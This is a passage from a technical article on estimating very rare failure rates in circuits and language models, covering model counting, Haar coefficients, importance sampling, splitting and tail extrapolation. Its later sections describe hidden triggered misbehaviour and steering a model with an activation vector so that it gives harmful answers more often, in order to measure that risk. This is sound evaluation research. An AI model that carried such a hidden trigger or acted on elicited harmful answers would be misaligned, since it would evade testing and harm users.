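The estimate is reliable because any two wrong inputs satisfy the constraints independently of each other. The number that satisfy them therefore has a variance no greater than its mean, 64. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that this number differs from 64 by 32 or more is at most 6.25%. Repeating the count nine times with fresh constraints and taking the median reduces the probability of an error that large to about one in 10,000.

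*A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013) introduced ApproxMC, whose estimate is within a factor of 1+ε of the true count with probability at least 1−δ. It was the first program with such a guarantee to handle formulas with tens of thousands of variables. The tolerance ε applies to the count and is not the circuit's error rate. The failure probability δ comes from the program's random choice of constraints, not from sampling test inputs.

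The method can measure error rates too small to sample because the solver searches directly for wrong inputs, which a random test would find only once in 2^64 attempts. If only a few inputs are wrong, the solver can list them all without parity constraints, which gives an exact count. If none are wrong, the result is an equivalence proof.

The main drawback is solving time. Pote, Meel and Yang report in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting* that ApproxMC makes hundreds of calls to a SAT solver for one count. Long parity constraints can make each call harder. If the solver cannot handle the miter even without these constraints, as with many multipliers, this method fails too.

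*Approximate Model Counting* (Tan and Yang, 2024) gives a machine-checked proof of ApproxMC's guarantee and a verified program that checks certificates from individual runs. The checker could certify 84.7% of instances within the time and memory limits set for the counter. It has to assume the random bits are trustworthy, because someone who could choose the constraints could pick ones that eliminate the inputs the circuit gets wrong and make a bad circuit look good.

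### Comparing signed sums of the truth table

Thornton studies another way to compare two readable circuits, based on a 2002 method developed with Drechsler and Günther. The method replaces each 0 in the truth table with +1 and each 1 with −1. The first Haar coefficient is the sum of the whole table, and the second is the sum of the top half minus the sum of the bottom half. The remaining coefficients compare the two halves of smaller and smaller blocks, down to pairs of neighbouring rows. A table with N rows has N coefficients, which together determine the function.

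Three-bit majority outputs 0 on four inputs and 1 on the other four, so its first coefficient is 0. The faulty circuit c AND (a OR b) outputs 0 on five inputs and 1 on three, so its first coefficient is 2. Each disagreement between the circuits changes this coefficient by 2, up or down, so the faulty circuit must be wrong on at least one of the eight inputs.

Matching coefficients are weaker evidence. Of the 256 functions of three bits, 70 have the same first coefficient as majority, 16 match its first two, four match its first four, and only majority itself matches all eight. Thornton gives an exact method for counting the functions that match the coefficients checked so far. If we again assume that all k of these functions are equally likely, the two circuits are equivalent with probability 1/k, which is 1 in 16 after two matches in this example.

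That premise is hard to defend for circuits, because design mistakes are not random. If a designer swaps two input wires, the number of 1s in the truth table stays the same, so the first coefficient never reveals the mistake. A correct redesign, however, is far more likely to match than a function drawn at random. The figure 1/k therefore measures how much the coefficients leave undetermined, and it should not be used as a confidence level.

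Treating the matches as independent overstates the evidence. Thornton shows that for ten coefficients that work down from the whole table without skipping a block, assuming independence understates the number of remaining functions by a factor that approaches 512 as the blocks grow.

Haar coefficients are better at finding differences. If two circuits differ on d of N inputs, a tester who tries inputs in random order without repeats needs (N+1)/(d+1) tests on average. The d differing inputs divide the others into d+1 gaps of equal average length, and the tester has to get through one gap to reach the first difference. For circuits with 14 input bits, Thornton compared this with the average number of coefficients needed:

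| Inputs on which the circuits differ | Coefficients needed | Random tests expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8,192.5 |
| 2 | 6.45 | 5,461.7 |
| 16 | 1.23 | 963.8 |
| 64 | 1.12 | 252.1 |

Two differences are harder to detect than one because they can cancel in the first coefficient when one turns a 0 into a 1 and the other turns a 1 into a 0. Thornton notes that computing a coefficient takes longer than running a random test, so the saving in time is smaller than it appears from the table. Counting the remaining functions also takes time, which grows with the size of the truth table. One count for 13 input bits took 49 seconds.

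The method does not work on a black box. Random samples can estimate the first coefficient, but a single wrong input changes it by only 2 out of a possible 2^n, far less than the sampling error.

### Importance sampling

With a black-box target, there is no formula to count, but a tester can still favour inputs that seem likely to fail and then correct for the bias. Let D be the distribution for which we want the error rate, and let Q, the proposal, be the distribution the tester samples from. The tester estimates the error rate under D by averaging over all tests, counting each failing input x as D(x)/Q(x) and each passing input as 0.

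For the equality comparator, D is uniform, so each pair of words has probability 2^-128. Suppose the proposal picks a random pair half the time and an equal pair the other half. Each equal pair then has a probability of about 2^-65 under Q, and its weight is

2^-128 / 2^-65 = 2^-63.

If the circuit always answers "different", about 500 of 1,000 tests fail. The estimated error rate is then 500/1,000 × 2^-63, or 2^-64, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Uniform testing would need about 2 × 10^22 tests for the same precision.

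Suppose instead that the comparator ignores the last bit of each word, which also gives an error rate of 2^-64. The proposal almost never produces a pair that differs only in that bit, so 1,000 tests will almost certainly all pass and the estimate will be 0. The method is still unbiased, because an extremely rare run would include a failing pair and give a huge overestimate. If the proposal produced only equal pairs, no run could include a failing pair, and the estimate would be 0 however many tests were run.

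Importance sampling cannot give a better guarantee than plain testing when the fault could be anywhere. After N tests without a failure, the failing inputs have a total probability of at most about 3/N under Q, with 95% confidence. By the earlier bound for a change of distribution, their total probability under D is at most W × 3/N, where W is the largest weight of any input. W is at least 1 because the probabilities under D and Q both add up to 1. In this example W is 2, the weight of every unequal pair, so the overall bound is twice as high as for uniform tests. For failures on equal pairs alone, though, 1,000 tests without a failure give a bound of about 3 × 10^-22.

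### Climbing towards failure in stages

Splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The tester needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failure. For the comparator, the score could be how many positions match, from the left, before the two words first differ.

The tester draws 1,000 random pairs and keeps those that match in the first position, about half of them. The tester then copies the remaining pairs to get back to 1,000, redraws all the later bits, and keeps the pairs that also match in the second position. After 64 stages, the remaining pairs are equal, and the always-"different" comparator fails on all of them. Multiplying the fractions kept at each stage gives an estimate near 2^-64, with a typical error of about 25%, from 64,000 sampled pairs.

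The score determines which faults the tester can find. A comparator that ignores the first bit fails only on pairs that differ in that bit and match everywhere else. The first stage discards all of these pairs, so the tester never reaches the fault. If the fault is a point function with a secret input, no score based on the circuit's answers can help, because being close to that input doesn't change the answers.

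Splitting works better for systems with a continuous output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, mention that Webb and colleagues used it on image classifiers in 2019. A classifier's scores for the right and wrong labels can show how close an image is to being misclassified, even when the classifier labels it correctly.

### Rare outputs of language models

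Language models raise the same problem, because a model queried billions of times a day will show behaviour that a test of a few thousand queries misses. Wu and Hilton studied how often a small model, given inputs from a stated distribution, ranks a particular token (a word or part of a word) first as the most likely to come next. They used over four billion random inputs to find tokens that rank first with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

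One importance-sampling method uses the model's gradients to favour input tokens that make the target output more likely. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs and favours those that come closer to producing that output. Importance sampling gave the best results overall.

It needs inputs that produce the rare output, though, and these can be impossible to find. Wu and Hilton consider behaviour that depends on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. If a model misbehaves only when those bits take one particular value, nobody knows how to search for an input that triggers the misbehaviour. But someone who understands the mechanism can treat the bits as random and estimate the probability as 2^-256.

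The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since looked for estimates based on a network's structure instead of samples. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that such methods can do at least as well as random sampling on anything that sampling can estimate. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture for one simple kind of neural network, with very wide layers and random, untrained weights. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says that using the approach to train frontier models is still a long way off. Like model counting, the approach requires access to the system's internals, so it would not reveal how often a learned circuit disagrees with a black-box target.

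*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query when its answers are sampled at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of 313 harmful queries led to a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random answers per query, 74% of the queries led to at least one harmful answer.

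One importance-sampling method draws answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. It creates the copy by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. It also mixes in some of the original model so that it can sample every answer the original can produce. The method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities around 10^-4 from 500 answers.

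Angell and colleagues also report much lower estimates, including 5 × 10^-12 for one query to the model Phi-4. Their 10,000 plain samples per query were too few to confirm this. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the altered copy rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often. A rewording of the same query had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10^-3, so even a correct estimate for one query is a poor guide to similar ones.

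### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extrapolation estimates the probability of failures that no test has produced by fitting a curve to the near misses. One of Wu and Hilton's methods fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any token, then calculates how often the gap would shrink to zero. If zero is six standard deviations from the average, the estimate is about 10^-9. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the fitted one, the true probability is about 25 times higher. Even a perfect fit in the middle of the curve does not guarantee that the tail is right. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, extrapolation beat plain sampling but not importance sampling.

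In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a sample of queries to a much larger set. They first estimate each sampled query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They extend this line to predict the highest elicitation probability in the larger set.

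For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^-6, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^-4. The exponent's magnitude falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending the line repeats that reduction for each further tenfold increase, which gives a p of about 10^-2.7, or 0.2%, for the top query in 10,000, and 10^-1.8, or 1.7%, for the top query in 100,000.

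When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their forecasts of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method adds the assumption that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the far tail, which the sample cannot confirm. It also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and it was tested only on increases in scale of up to a factor of 1,000.

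Later work builds on this. Angell and colleagues closely predicted the worst-case risk on 70% of a set of 7,725 reworded queries from their importance-sampling estimates for the other 30%. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* presents Logit Path Extrapolation, which estimates the probability of rare behaviour in one fixed scenario instead of across many prompts.

Extrapolation is harder to apply to a learned circuit because the circuit is either right or wrong on each input. If it passes every test, the tester has no near misses to fit without defining a score for how close it came to failing. Even then, a fault triggered only by a secret input might not affect that score.

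It is more natural for physical faults in circuits, whose causes vary continuously. In *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026) simulated circuits at very low voltage, where random differences between transistors often make single gates fail. They found that a circuit fails with probability of about cN·P^k, where N is the number of gates, P is the probability that a gate fails, c is about one half, and k rises to about 8 at the lowest voltage. With P at 1% and k at 8, they quote a failure probability of 10^-16, which leaves out the factor cN. Including it gives 5 × 10^-13 for a circuit of 10,000 gates.

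Their simulations ran until each estimate was accurate to 1%, which takes about 10,000 failures. Observing that many failures at a failure probability of 5 × 10^-13 would take 2 × 10^16 simulated circuits and at least 2 × 10^20 gate evaluations, while the whole study used about 10^18 evaluations. The figure therefore depends on the fitted law holding at failure rates far below those the simulations could measure.
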